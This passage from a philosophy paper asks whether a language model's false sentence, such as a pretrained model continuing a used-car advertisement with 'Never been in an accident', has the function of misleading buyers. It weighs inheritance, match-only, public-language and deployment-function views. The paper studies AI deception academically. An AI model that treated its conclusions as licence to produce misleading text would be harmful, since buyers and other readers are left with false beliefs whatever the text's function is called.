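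Lederman and Mahowald doubt that the comparison with copiers fully explains what models produce. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure and give true facts about that person under an invented name. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was later executed. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but training texts are unlikely to have used it for him, so it probably did not inherit that reference. They suggest that such cases are evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least for anyone who gives some credence to the view that a system has these states if they explain its behaviour well. If models have intentions, a misleading sentence could get its purpose from the model's intention, without inheriting one from the author.

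Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that an output inherits even the meaning of the text it imitates. They argue that words could mean many things, that a speaker's intentions and beliefs are needed to settle which, and that models lack the right ones. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because the copier preserves what Carson meant. But if an ant happened to leave a trail in the shape of a sentence, a photograph of the trail would be as meaningless as the trail itself. Readers treat a model's output as if a competent speaker had produced it, which gives it only an "ersatz" meaning.

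They use this point against the appeal to intelligibility. If a sentence is intelligible whenever a reader could interpret it by the conventions of some language, then a model's outputs are intelligible, but this gives them only ersatz meaning. If the reader's interpretation must also agree with the producer's, the outputs are unintelligible, because the model has no interpretation for the reader's to agree with. This dilemma is a weaker objection to inherited purpose than to inherited meaning. A buyer who reads an ersatz meaning into the advertisement still ends up with a false belief, and the predatory firefly's flashes can deceive without being sentences of any language.

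Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another objection, which carries over more directly. They imagine a language, English*, with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If people had written the same training text in English*, the model would plausibly learn the same weights and produce the same outputs. They conclude that models are sensitive to statistical stand-ins for intelligibility and not to intelligibility itself. Similarly for purpose, suppose that students had written all the deceptive advertisements in the training data as classroom exercises, with no wish to fool anyone. With the same words in the data, the model would still learn to deny the crash.

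This does not settle the matter for a historical theory of function. A photocopier would also treat a page of English and an identical page of English* in the same way, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies typically preserve the meanings of their originals. On Millikan's theory, too, identical devices with different histories can make products with different functions. The defender can therefore say that a model trained on the words of real liars inherits their purpose, while one trained on the students' exercises does not. But the case shows how the model differs from the chameleon. Hiding from predators helps explain why the chameleon's pigment mechanism spread, whereas the model would have learned the same denial from the same words even if no buyer had ever believed one.

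### From a liar's words to a liar's purpose

The step from "produce what a liar would write" to "mislead" most needs defending. Premise 4 is about the sentence the seller would have written, which would have had the seller's intention behind it. The model's sentence has the same words but a different producer. To reach the conclusion, we also need the principle that if a device is supposed to produce what someone else would produce, its product is supposed to do what theirs would have done.

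This principle is not part of Millikan's theory. In her theory, a product's derived functions serve the further functions of the whole relational structure. In the otter's case, the structure is that the baby eats what its mother eats, and the further function of that structure is to feed the baby. In the model's case, the structure is that the continuation matches what the author would write. The defender still has to show that this match has the further function of doing what the author wanted.

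One way to try is to read premise 1 more strongly, so that continuing a text as its author would means doing what the author is doing, which here is deceiving buyers. Since adapted devices can have relational functions of their own, a model might form a temporary internal state that is adapted to this seller and has the function of keeping the crash hidden. Whether models represent authors' aims at all is partly an experimental question. But even if a model represented the seller's aim accurately, pretraining would have favoured such representations because they help to predict the seller's words. That would give them the function of helping to produce those words, but something more would be needed to give them the function of achieving the seller's aim.

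*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also defends the view that models' outputs have meaning, but it relies on copying instead of derived functions. It applies Millikan's theory of language, on which people keep reproducing a word partly because of its stabilizing function, the effect that keeps speakers using it and hearers responding to it in the same way. A new instance of the word is meaningful if this function helps explain why it appears. The paper argues that pretraining makes models sensitive to the factors that lead people to use a word, so the word's function helps explain its appearance in their output. The function does not help explain why the word appears in the output of a simple program that chooses each word based only on the previous one.

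The same reasoning might cover the lie. Sellers deny crashes because denials mislead buyers, and the model has learned when sellers do this, so the misleading effect of past denials helps to explain the model's denial. This improves on the comparison with the otter because it makes effects on buyers part of the output's history, though only indirectly. A lie that fooled nobody is as useful for training as one that sold the car, because the model is trained only on the words. Successful lies can influence the model more only if sellers repeat them and so put more of them into the training data.

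*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* also argues that pretraining alone plausibly gives a model no function directed at the world, since a model could learn to predict an artificial language whose words referred to nothing. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, similarly hold that models trained only by pretraining do not produce outputs with descriptive functions. This conflicts with the inheritance view, because if a model's continuation of a lie inherits the function of misleading, its continuation of an encyclopedia article should inherit the function of describing the world.

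If we nevertheless accept the further principle, "Never been in an accident" in the car advertisement has the derived function of making buyers believe that the car was never in a crash. If a buyer believes it, the sentence deceives that buyer in Artiga and Paternotte's sense, whether or not the model has intentions or anything to gain from the sale. If a buyer has already noticed the damage and doesn't believe it, the sentence still has the function of misleading but fails to perform it, just as a yellowish chameleon on a green leaf fails to hide. Without the principle, the argument shows only that the model was supposed to produce the sentence.

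## The view that an output is only supposed to match

A pretrained model may be supposed to produce text that matches what people write, without that text being supposed to do anything to a reader. On this view, as on the inheritance view, the model has a relational function, but training gave the match no further function. The sentence "Never been in an accident" then gets no function from the model, whether to mislead buyers or to inform them.

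### After a good prediction

A chameleon's pigment mechanism hides the animal by making its skin match its surroundings. The green skin it produces is therefore for hiding, which is a further effect of matching. To find a derived function for a model's sentence, we would likewise have to find something further that the model is supposed to achieve by matching.

Pretraining offers few candidates. At each point in a document, the training program computes a penalty,

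penalty = −log₂ P(next piece | text so far),

where P is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If the model gave the seller's next word a probability of one quarter, the penalty is 2 bits, and if it gave one half, the penalty is 1 bit. The adjustments to the weights make such penalties smaller, and a penalty is the same whether the advertisement fooled a buyer or nobody ever read it.

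The model also writes no sentences during this process, because the document always continues with the author's own next word. So the model had written no sentences whose effects on readers could help explain why training produced the weights it did.

In *Biofunctions*, Millikan holds that a trait has a function only if its lineage survived because of a correlation between the trait and its effect, and a correlation needs negative cases as well as positive ones. Some ancestral chameleons matched their backgrounds and escaped, while others matched badly and got eaten. Misleading could be a function of the model in the same way only if some weight settings had lasted because they misled readers and others had disappeared because they did not, and pretraining contains no cases of either kind.

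Liars' sentences tend to mislead, so a device that reproduces them well will tend to produce misleading sentences. One could object that selection for matching therefore preserved a tendency to mislead as well. But Millikan adopts Elliott Sober's distinction between what selection merely preserves and what it selects *for*, and a pretrained model's tendency to mislead looks merely preserved, like the heart's thumping.

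The fact that people, not predators, set up the training is not a problem for the objector. Millikan counts herding sheep as a function of some of a collie's behaviour, and people bred collies for it. But suppose a breeder wants lizards whose skin matches coloured cards. She puts each lizard on a card, measures the difference in colour with an instrument, and breeds from the closest matches. She keeps no predators and has no plans for the lizards beyond the measurement.

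After many generations, the lizards' pigment mechanism has the function of matching the card, and a lizard that turns yellow on a green card has failed at something. Its descendants' green skin is still not for hiding. If one of them escaped and a hawk overlooked it on a leaf, that would be luck. Hiding could become a function of the colour if it went on to save many later lizards, but the first one to escape has no such history behind it. A pretrained model whose sentence happens to fool a buyer is in much the same position. (Developers, unlike this breeder, do have plans for what they train, and their purposes might give a model's sentences functions by another route.)

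There may be smaller effects beyond the match. A good prediction receives a low penalty, which helps preserve the weights that produced it, so perhaps an output also has the function of getting a low penalty. But this function adds very little to the match, and nobody computes a penalty for a sentence a model writes for a car buyer.

Another candidate function of a word is to help later words fit, since a model generating text continues from its own earlier words. But this effect did not contribute to the training either, because in the kind of pretraining described here, each prediction continues from the human author's words, not the model's.

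Strictly, then, the output sentence has no derived function. The mechanism is supposed to produce a match, and the sentence is what it produces. One can still say that the sentence is supposed to fit the document, as long as one doesn't mean that it has a function to perform on readers.

The view also implies that a pretrained model's honest text does not have the function of informing anyone. If the model continues a first-aid manual, and the manual's author would have given the wrong dose, the model does its job by giving the wrong dose too. Pretraining involved no readers, so it is hard to see how it could have given the advice the function of informing them, although many people will find this conclusion hard to accept when the advice is useful.

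### Leaves and nectar

A second argument is that matching a thing does not give the matcher that thing's function. Leaves are green because of the pigment they use for photosynthesis. A chameleon may match a leaf's colour perfectly, but its skin does not acquire the function of photosynthesis by doing so. Likewise, a sentence would not acquire the function of misleading just by matching a liar's.

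A defender of inheritance could fairly object that the chameleon example is too easy, because a chameleon's skin can't photosynthesise, whereas the model's sentence can mislead a buyer just as well as the seller's could.

The bee dance is a better test. The function of a plant's nectar is to attract insects that carry pollen. A dance adapted to the nectar also brings such insects to the flowers, so it has the effect that the nectar is for. Yet the dance's function is to bring in food, because that is what such dances did for ancestral bees. It does not take on the plant's purpose from the nectar. If helping the flowers were also a function of the dance, that would have to be because helping them had helped the bees.

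Millikan holds that the nectar gets no function from the dance mechanism and that, strictly, only the whole relation has a function. This does not quite settle the matter, because the inheritance view needs a function to pass in the other direction, from the thing matched to the product.

The liar determines which sentence the model should produce. Under Millikan's theory, the liar would also determine the sentence's purpose only if something in the model's own history made that so.

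### A bird that copies alarm calls

Fork-tailed drongos offer a closer parallel to the case of sentences than the animals adapted to leaves and nectar do, because drongos copy signals. These African birds follow other animals, including meerkats and birds called pied babblers, and give alarm calls when they see a predator. The other animals run for cover, and can spend less time on watch when a drongo is nearby. But when one of them finds a large item of food, the drongo may give an alarm with no predator in sight and take the food that the animal abandons.

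For *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014) followed 64 wild drongos in the Kalahari Desert for 847.5 hours and recorded 688 attempted thefts. Stolen food made up 23 per cent of the drongos' diet by mass. Researchers had recorded 51 types of call in false alarms, of which 6 were the drongos' own and 45 copied other species' alarms. Drongos that could copy a particular species' alarm used it more often when stealing from that species than when stealing from others.

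To find out whether the copying helped, the team gave food to 20 babblers and played each of them four drongo calls, 20 minutes apart. The calls were a territorial call with no alarm, a drongo's own alarm, a drongo's copy of a starling's alarm, and a drongo's copy of a babbler's alarm. The babblers took longer to go back to their food after the copied alarms than after the drongo's own. It made no difference whether the drongo had copied a starling or a babbler.

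A babbler's alarm at a hawk is presumably for getting other babblers to safety. Drongos copy the alarm when there is no hawk, and they get food by doing so. This different history gives the copy a deceptive function that the original never had. If functions passed from a signal to its copies, the drongo's false alarm would also be for getting babblers to safety, and it would count as a failed warning, which leaves out why the drongo calls.

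If an honest signal can have a deceptive copy, we should expect that a deceptive signal can have a copy whose purpose is not to deceive. The playback experiment is close to an example. A babbler that left its food on hearing the recording was as mistaken as one that a drongo robs, but the researchers played the call to measure the babbler's response, not to take its food. The recording got its purpose from them rather than from the drongo.

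Drongos also complicate the example because they do not use copied calls only for theft. Adams (2014), in *Fork-Tailed Drongos (Dicrurus adsimilis) use different types of mimicked alarm calls*, describes such calls in response to different kinds of threat. The same copied call might therefore warn babblers on one occasion and help a drongo rob them on another. To know what a particular call is for, we need to know both that drongos steal and what led this drongo to give the call. We cannot learn what it is for, in either case, from the purpose of the starling or babbler whose call the drongo copies.

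### Selection for an effect

The drongo example also suggests the best reply for the view that a copy inherits its original's function. The babbler's alarm and the drongo's copy differ in their eventual purpose, but they share the more immediate purpose of making babblers run for cover. The drongo benefits from copying only because the copy affects listeners as the original does. So a mechanism can be selected to reproduce the effect of what it copies as well as the form. The copy then has part of the original's function, although it gets that function from the copier's history. If a language model were a mechanism of this kind, its imitation of a liar's sentence would be supposed to do what the liar's sentence does.

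Millikan's theory does not rule this out. Whether it applies to a given copier depends on whether the effect or only the form has guided the copying. The second half of the drongo study shows how one might tell which.

Flower and colleagues played three alarms in a row to 22 babblers. When all three were the same, the babblers' response weakened. When the third was of a different type, the response did not weaken, even if the change was from a copied starling alarm to the drongo's own. The third starling alarm in a row was as accurate a copy as the first but worked less well, so an alarm's effect did not depend on its accuracy alone.

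Wild drongos behave as if a call's effect is what counts. In 151 repeat attempts to steal from the same target, drongos changed the type of call about 74 per cent of the time. They were more likely to change it after a failed attempt, and those that changed it after a failure were more likely to get the food. Selection only for accurate copying would not explain why a drongo drops an accurate copy. Flower and colleagues leave open whether drongos do this by understanding what their victims think or by some simpler means. The answer doesn't affect the question of function, because either way the victims' reactions help explain which call comes next.

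The corresponding test for a language model keeps the words of the training documents fixed and changes what those words did to readers. The reply works only if training would then produce different weights. Weight settings whose continuations misled readers as the original had done would have to do better in training than settings whose continuations did not, and do better because their continuations misled readers.

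A model that has only been pretrained fails this test because it receives the same penalties for the same words. The reply therefore describes a possible kind of model, but not this kind. A model trained with rewards based on readers' reactions could pass.

A defender might still look for the effect inside the model, which may predict a lying seller's words better if it first estimates what a buyer would come to believe. But this estimate, like a representation of the seller's aim, would serve only to make the copy accurate, whereas the drongo's copying serves to affect the babbler.

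### What the model's states represent

The match-only view has appeared in print in two main forms, both about what a model's internal states represent. Both draw on *teleosemantics*, a family of theories, including Millikan's, that explains what a state represents by what it is supposed to do. When a frog shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt, we can say that its brain misrepresented the dirt as a fly, because the system that controls the tongue is for catching flies. If pretraining gives a model only the job of fitting text, we would expect its states to represent text and not the things text describes, such as cars.

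The philosopher Patrick Butlin reached this conclusion in 2021. As *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* explains the idea, predicting words concerns probable relations between words, so it is not directed at features of the world. Butlin inferred what information a system's parts need from what the whole system is supposed to do. A chatbot meant to diagnose patients, for example, needs to track their rashes. GPT-3, a leading language model at the time, was only meant to continue texts, so it needed information about words.

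GPT-3 could nevertheless answer trivia questions, and got 64.3 per cent right on one test without any helpful context. Butlin thought that information about sentences was enough to explain this. To answer that Richard I was king of England immediately before John, a model needs only the information that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. This explanation also fits the expectation that such a model will repeat common misconceptions.

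*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* notes that Butlin has since modified this position. His 2025 paper with Viebahn still denies that the outputs of a merely pretrained model have the function of describing anything, which is the part of the position most relevant to the advertisement.

The other form of the verdict comes from *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. It argues that the internal states of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics, or facts about which words appear together, and that fine-tuning, a form of post-training, redirects those states toward human beliefs as people express them in texts and in their labels on a model's outputs. It also argues that, at least for understanding, a system can be competent in matters concerning the world without having states directed at the world. The verdict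 therefore doesn't deny the model's abilities, and a model whose states represented only word patterns might write a very good denial of the crash.

Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, reaches a similar result about a simpler system, an algorithm that assigns each word a list of numbers. On Mallory's analysis, the numbers represent facts about the contexts in which the word appears. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, is more doubtful about the whole approach. Teleosemantics gained its credibility from animals that selection had shaped for tasks like feeding and fleeing. Cojocariu argues that it loses that credibility when applied to systems selected for adequate language, which depend on human raters for their connection to the world.

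Others contest these verdicts. Goldstein and Levinstein reject the argument that a model trained to predict words cannot represent the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) calls it a "live empirical possibility" that text-based models represent the world. A structural resemblance between a model's states and the world would amount to representation only if the resemblance also played the right role in how the model works.

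Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that, in some limited domains, pretraining alone may select for states that represent the world. They suggest games as one such domain, because a model that has seen enough records of play may be able to learn the rules. GPT-4 could play tic-tac-toe without anyone explaining the rules.

The match-only view of outputs could survive even if models do represent what they write about. Suppose a model learns tic-tac-toe from records of games between small children, and its states represent the board. When it continues such a game, the best prediction will sometimes be a blunder. Representing the board helps the model predict the blunder, but its training never gave its moves the function of winning. In the same way, a model might represent the crash, and even the buyer's ignorance of it, while its denial had no function beyond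 fitting the advertisement. Evidence about representation shows how a model arrives at a sentence, but to find a derived function we need to know what the sentence was supposed to lead to.

### The verdict on the advertisement

On the match-only view, "Never been in an accident" succeeds if this seller would have written it, even though the car has been in a crash. If the seller would have hidden the crash, a sentence disclosing it would be true but a worse prediction. On this view, neither sentence has the function of telling buyers anything.

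On the functional account of deception, the denial therefore does not deceive a buyer who believes it. The buyer ends up with the same false belief as a liar's victim and may overpay for the car by as much. But the belief is a by-product of the match, as a hawk's would be if it overlooked the breeder's escaped lizard.

For a model that has had only pretraining, this view is better supported than inheritance because it adds no principle to Millikan's theory. But it covers only the functions that a sentence could get from the model's training. If a seller pastes the denial into a real advertisement to hide a real crash, the seller has given it the purpose of misleading and has deceived the buyer.

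## The view that functions come from public language and from makers and users

Even if pretraining gives a model's sentences no function beyond the match, they may still get functions from the language they are in, or from the people who make and use the model. "Never been in an accident" is an English sentence, and people used English sentences to tell one another things long before anyone trained a language model. People also built and ran the model that produced the sentence, presumably for a reason. The sentence could get a function in either way without the model having adapted its output to a liar.

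### What keeps a form of words in use

Millikan holds that the meaning of a word or sentence form is primarily its proper function. To find that function, she asks why people keep using the form. "Hello" describes nothing, but people keep using it because it gets a response they want.

In *The Language-Thought Partnership*, Millikan calls a function of this kind a *stabilizing function*, because it keeps speakers using a form and hearers responding to it in the same way. Speakers would have little reason to keep making requests if hearers stopped complying, and hearers would stop complying if speakers made requests only to play tricks. The form therefore has to serve both sides often enough for them to continue, though their ultimate aims may differ. A shopkeeper and a customer both want the customer to know the price of a coat, but the shopkeeper hopes for a sale and the customer for a bargain.

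Imperatives have the stabilizing function of getting hearers to comply, and questions have that of getting true answers. Indicative sentences, which state things, have the function of producing true beliefs in hearers. Millikan includes "true" because of how hearers benefit, even though speakers can often gain from false beliefs. She explains in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) that people keep turning the sentences they hear into beliefs because this gives them useful knowledge often enough. If too many of the sentences around a child were false, the child could not learn to understand the language.

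"Often enough" can mean much less than always, as it can with mating displays. In Millikan's example, a child who pesters adults for treats will keep pestering if it occasionally works. The indicative form can therefore stay in use despite a great many lies, without lying becoming its function.

Speakers don't need to know the functions of their words. When a small child says "More juice!", one function of the words is to make an adult believe that she wants juice, even though the child may not have the concept of a belief. This makes the theory easy to apply to language models, because we don't first have to settle whether a model has intentions.

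### A lie with two functions

Suppose the seller writes the advertisement without help from a model. On Millikan's theory, the things people make have the functions their makers intended, and writers make their sentences. The seller's sentence therefore has two proper functions. One is the stabilizing function of its words and grammatical pattern, which is a direct function with a long history. The other is a derived function, which comes from the seller's purpose.

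In most honest talk, the speaker's purpose includes the public function. Someone who says "The shop closes at five" to make a friend hurry is trying to do so by giving the friend a true belief. Millikan notes that in a deliberate lie, the speaker's purpose conflicts with the public function.

The words of the advertisement are supposed to give buyers a true belief about the car. Because the car was in a crash, they fail to perform this public function even if every buyer believes them. The seller wants buyers to believe the words although they are false, so that they will pay more for the car. The words still achieve the seller's immediate purpose whenever a buyer believes them.

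A sentence can also fulfill its public-language function but fail to fulfill the speaker's purpose, as when a would-be liar has the facts wrong and accidentally tells the truth. The table below assumes that the buyer believes the sentence in each case.

| The car and the seller | The words' function of producing a true belief | The seller's immediate purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No crash, and the seller honestly says so | Performed | To inform: achieved |
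| A crash that the seller doesn't know about | Not performed | To inform: not achieved |
| A crash that the seller hides | Not performed | To mislead: achieved |
| No crash, but the seller wrongly thinks there was one and tries to hide it | Performed | To mislead: not achieved |

The liar also depends on the public function. Buyers believe the advertisement because they respond to it as they do to indicative sentences generally, and they do so because such sentences have been true often enough. If nearly all denials of this kind were false, buyers would learn to ignore them, including the liar's.

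Millikan thinks that a conventional act can have a purpose of its own, in addition to the speaker's, so a sentence used to deceive can still be for conveying truth. In *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts* (1998), she points out that a person can order someone to do a thing while expecting them to fail, and mean only to trick them into starting. That is still an order, just as the seller's lie is still a statement, with the function that statements have.

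On the functional account of deception, the seller's sentence deceives a buyer who believes it because one of its functions is to mislead, even though another is to convey truth. But the function of misleading comes entirely from the seller.

### The same words without the seller

When a pretrained model writes the denial, no seller has made the sentence, but it is still in English. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Jumbly Grindrod argues that using English can be enough for a model's words to have their usual meanings. Grindrod doubts that pretraining alone can make a model's internal states be about the world, but a theory of linguistic meaning requires less of whoever produces the words, because they already had meanings in an existing language.

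Grindrod supports this with two theories, one of which is the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names. According to Evans, some people in a community deal with a thing directly and add to what the community knows about it. Others only pick up its name and the information that goes with it, as everyone alive today has done with Aristotle. Grindrod puts language models in the second group. Like anyone who mentions Aristotle today, they depend on other people's dealings with the world.

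The other theory, Millikan's, requires no particular mental state behind a word. On this theory, an indicative sentence has the function of producing a belief even when it produces none. A model's statement can therefore have that function even if it convinces no one and no mind behind it wants to convince anyone.

If Grindrod is right, the model's denial can have the same public function as the seller's lie, which is to give a reader a true belief about the car. It can do so without the lie's private function, because that comes from the seller's wish to mislead and not from the language.

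This gives us a second standard for judging the output. The denial may be a better prediction than an admission that the car was in a crash, but only the admission could do what such English sentences are for. Likewise, when a model continues a bad first-aid manual, the wrong dose it gives can be an excellent prediction and still fail at its public function. A model's good advice can have the function of informing readers because it is in English, even if training gave it no such function.

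### Whether generated text is a copy

A stabilizing function belongs to things that people reproduce, so the argument requires that the model's words reproduce earlier ones. Millikan counts an act as reproduced if its form depends on the form of earlier acts, so that it would have been different if they had differed in certain respects. This dependence can come directly from imitation or indirectly from instruction or training, and it need not be conscious. For example, people in different cultures stand at different distances when they talk, and they learn the local distance without noticing, because others move when they stand too close or too far away.

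A model's output seems to pass this test. If English speakers had always written "smash" where they now write "accident", a model that learned from their texts would have written "Never been in a smash." By contrast, an ant whose trail happened to form the letters would have left the same trail whatever English speakers wrote.

A model's sentence can have a public function without having a derived one, even if nobody has written that sentence before. Millikan says that people usually reproduce words and the grammatical patterns that words go into, rather than whole sentences. These words and patterns keep their functions in new combinations.

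But Millikan's definition of a direct function requires more than copying. The copy must also exist partly because earlier ones did their job. This connection is much longer for a pretrained model than for human speakers, who reproduce forms of words because they want to have the same effects on hearers again. Hearers learned things from indicative sentences, so people kept using them, so the training texts are full of them, so the model produces them. No effect on the model's own readers helped to shape its weights. Grindrod acknowledges a difference, since in a model's case a word's function explains its appearance by way of a massive analysis of past usage, and concludes that models use language meaningfully but in "a quite particular, non-human way".

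A classroom example suggests that the longer connection may be enough. Suppose a pupil practising handwriting fills a page with "The train leaves at noon", which the teacher chose for its letters. There is no train, and nobody is meant to learn about one. Yet the line seems to be an English statement, in a form that exists because such statements have informed people. A requirement that each copy be made *for the sake of* its public function would exclude both the pupil's line and the model's, but it would also exclude much of what people recite, rehearse or repeat without thinking.

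But accepting the longer connection creates a difficulty. Lies have fooled people, and their success helps explain why the training texts contain them. If a history of informing people can give a model's sentence the function of informing, it may seem that a history of misleading people could give it the function of misleading.

The answer depends on exactly what the model copies. In Millikan's example, a raised hand is a vote in one setting and a request to speak in another, depending on which earlier hand-raisings it was copied from. The denial would inherit a misleading function only if the earlier uses it was copied from included lies that people had repeated because they fooled someone. Most lies don't spread this way. A seller who wants to hide a crash usually puts ordinary words together and relies on their ordinary effect.

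Some dishonest writing probably does spread by copying. Fraudsters who write to strangers about an unclaimed fortune often reuse one another's wording, presumably because it has worked. Misleading could then be a direct function of the wording, as it is of the capuchins' false alarms. It would not be a stabilizing function, because the victims gain nothing from responding. If a model closely reproduced such a letter, its text might have the function of misleading simply because it is a copy, and this explanation would not need the principle that a product inherits the purpose of what it imitates.

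"Never been in an accident" is a weaker candidate because honest sellers write it too. The note about the crash may lead the model to rely more on what dishonest sellers have written, but even then the sentence would descend from a line of lies only if those sellers had been copying one another.

### What the designers wanted

A sentence has the same public function in an honest advertisement, a lie and a novel. To tell these cases apart, we have to appeal to somebody's purposes. Even if a language model has none, its designers did, so we can appeal to theirs.

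Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, argues that a model's outputs can have meanings and be true or false because of what its designers intended. In Millikan's terms, Wheeler says, the designers gave the model the proper function of producing true sentences relevant to particular queries. Similarly, a thermostat that displays the temperature has no intentions, but its makers designed it to state truths, and it does so when it works as they intended.

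Designers can't have each output in mind, and Wheeler addresses this with an example about a bank. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account. When the bank's computer sends a message addressed to "Samuel", the name refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. The customer's form, the programmer's work and the general aims of the bank and its clients are enough to determine which one. Similarly, a developer who has never heard of this car could still have a general purpose that covers a sentence about it.

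Wheeler rejects Koch's view that names in a model's output refer by way of a chain of communication that runs through the training texts. Wheeler argues that training uses those texts only as evidence about sequences of words, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what Kant meant by any sentence. Wheeler relies partly on ChatGPT's descriptions of its own workings, which are weak evidence, but the argument from designers' intentions doesn't depend on them. Wheeler still thinks the training texts are relevant, since an accidental duplicate of a model would not produce truths.

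The proposal fits a system that answers factual questions, but it fits less well when an assistant also writes stories. If the assistant's whole function were to produce true sentences, it would malfunction almost constantly while writing a novel. A natural revision is to say that developers want an assistant to give users what they ask for, within limits, and that truth matters when a user wants information. But then the function of a particular sentence depends largely on the user.

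### Two users and one sentence

Iwan Williams brings users into the definition itself, in a paper for ESPP (2026), a conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. According to Williams (2026), in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an AI system has a *deployment function* of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it on some other task, such as predicting text. ("Etiological" functions are those that come from a thing's causal history, as Millikan's do.)

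Williams is mainly interested in what a model's internal parts represent. Hurshman argued in 2024 that the parts of an opaque network can't get functions from engineers' intentions, because the engineers don't know what the parts do. Williams replies with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. Forming the plates was the minerals' function because it contributed to that purpose. A part of a network can likewise have a function if it contributes to what people use the whole system for.

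Williams also argues that deployment functions suit researchers who study the insides of models, because they usually want to predict and fix failures in the tasks that people now use a model for. The model's present use therefore matters more to them than the roles its parts acquired in training. This is a good reason to prefer deployment functions in that kind of research, but a weaker one for deception, because on the functional account deception depends on why a misleading thing exists, which is a matter of history. Still, a user's purpose is part of a sentence's history. If someone runs a model to get a sentence that will fool buyers, that purpose helps explain why the sentence exists.

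Suppose two people give the same pretrained model the same text, the private note about the crash followed by the opening of the advertisement. One is selling a real car and wants wording that hides its crash. The other is writing a novel about a crooked dealer. The model gives both of them "Never been in an accident."

The seller obtained the sentence in order to mislead buyers, so it has that function before the advertisement appears and even if no buyer ever reads it. The sentence is then like a lie that the seller wrote unaided, with a public function of conveying truth and a private one of misleading. The novelist's sentence is instead supposed to show readers, who have just seen the note, that the dealer is lying, and it can do this only if they don't believe it. The model and its input are the same in both cases, so the difference between the two sentences can't come from them.

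A third person might paste in the same documents without reading the note, hoping for an accurate advertisement. The denial then serves neither its public function nor this user's purpose. If the user publishes it and a buyer believes it, the user has misled the buyer without deceiving them, just as the father misled his son by sincerely giving him the wrong location for his keys.

Williams's definition is broader than Millikan's theory in one respect, because it counts using a thing for some purpose as enough to give it a function. Millikan separates what a thing is for from what it merely functions as, like a rock that functions as a paperweight. If a dishonest seller found the denial in someone else's old files, Millikan could say that the seller had merely found a use for the sentence there. This makes little difference in practice, because the seller has to make a new copy of the words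 to show them to buyers, and that copy is the seller's own product.

Williams's definition also allows one system to have conflicting functions. A company may design an assistant to tell the truth while a customer uses it to write false advertisements, and the definition doesn't rank the company's purpose above the customer's. This is not a serious problem for sentences, since a human liar's sentence already has two conflicting functions. It is more of a problem when we ask whether the assistant worked properly.

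There is still dispute about how far human purposes determine the functions of AI systems. This was one of the questions for the University of Copenhagen's *Workshop on Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, scheduled for November 2026, along with whether theories of artefacts might serve better than the standard frameworks. The programme listed another talk by Williams.

### When the designers wanted only predictions

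Wheeler writes about ChatGPT, which has had post-training. The developers of a model with only pretraining may have wanted only good predictions and may never have intended it to produce true sentences. In that case, their intentions add nothing to the match, and the denial is what they wanted if the seller would have written it.

One reply is that few developers care about prediction for its own sake, and that they train such models so that other people can build products on them or put them to many uses. This is true, but a developer can want a model to be useful in general without wanting any particular sentence to be true. A developer who wants a faithful model of human writing will want it to continue a lie as a lie.

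A better reply is that purposes other than the designers' also count. The maker of a printing press may care only that it prints clean copies, but a pamphlet printed on it has whatever purpose its publisher had in printing it. Likewise, people who run a pretrained model can supply purposes that its designers lacked, whether or not the designers' aims give the model itself a function. The public function of an English sentence doesn't depend on the designers' aims either.

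This reply requires somebody to have a purpose for the sentence. If a program ran a pretrained model and saved its output to a disk that nobody meant to read, the sentences would have only whatever functions came with the language, because no user would have given them others.

### What each source implies for the advertisement

As a piece of public language, "Never been in an accident" is supposed to give its reader a true belief. The car was in a crash, so the statement is defective. On the functional account of deception, it deceives a buyer who relies on it only if misleading is also one of its functions, and public language does not give it that function.

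If the model's designers intended it to produce true sentences, as Wheeler holds of ChatGPT, then the denial is a malfunction, like a thermostat displaying 70 degrees in a freezing house. If they only wanted it to continue the document accurately, their purpose doesn't give the denial the function of informing or misleading buyers.

If we extend Williams's deployment functions to the sentence, its function depends on who ran the model and why. When a seller runs the model to hide the crash, the denial's function is to mislead, and it deceives any buyer who believes it. The denial has no such function when a researcher runs the model only to see how it will continue the document. A buyer who later found the denial in the researcher's files and believed it would be making a mistake that nobody had planned.

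## Whether pretraining gives a model a relational function

The inheritance view and the match-only view both assume that a pretrained model has the relational function of continuing a text as its author would. The main support for this assumption so far is a comparison between training and natural selection. If the comparison fails and nothing replaces it, the model has no function that could pass to its sentences. "Never been in an accident" would then have only the functions that come from public language and from people's purposes.

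A network could get a relational function by being a copy of earlier things that did the same job, by outlasting alternatives that did it worse, or by deriving the function from its makers' purposes.

### Copies and growing bodies

Millikan's direct functions belong to things with a lineage of copies. But Millikan points out that it isn't enough for members of the lineage to help produce their successors, because every stage of a cyclical process does that. Rain fills lakes, lake water evaporates into clouds, and the clouds produce more rain, but rain has no function. The lineage must also have won out over actual competitors because of what its members did.

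Pretraining, by contrast, adjusts a single set of weights. In its simplest form, the rule for each weight *w* is

new *w* = old *w* − η × (slope of the penalty with respect to *w*),

where the slope is how fast the penalty would rise if that weight alone increased slightly, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If raising the weight would raise the penalty, the training program lowers the weight, and the other way round. The program does this for all the weights at once and overwrites the old values. It does not make several variants of the network, test them and copy the best.

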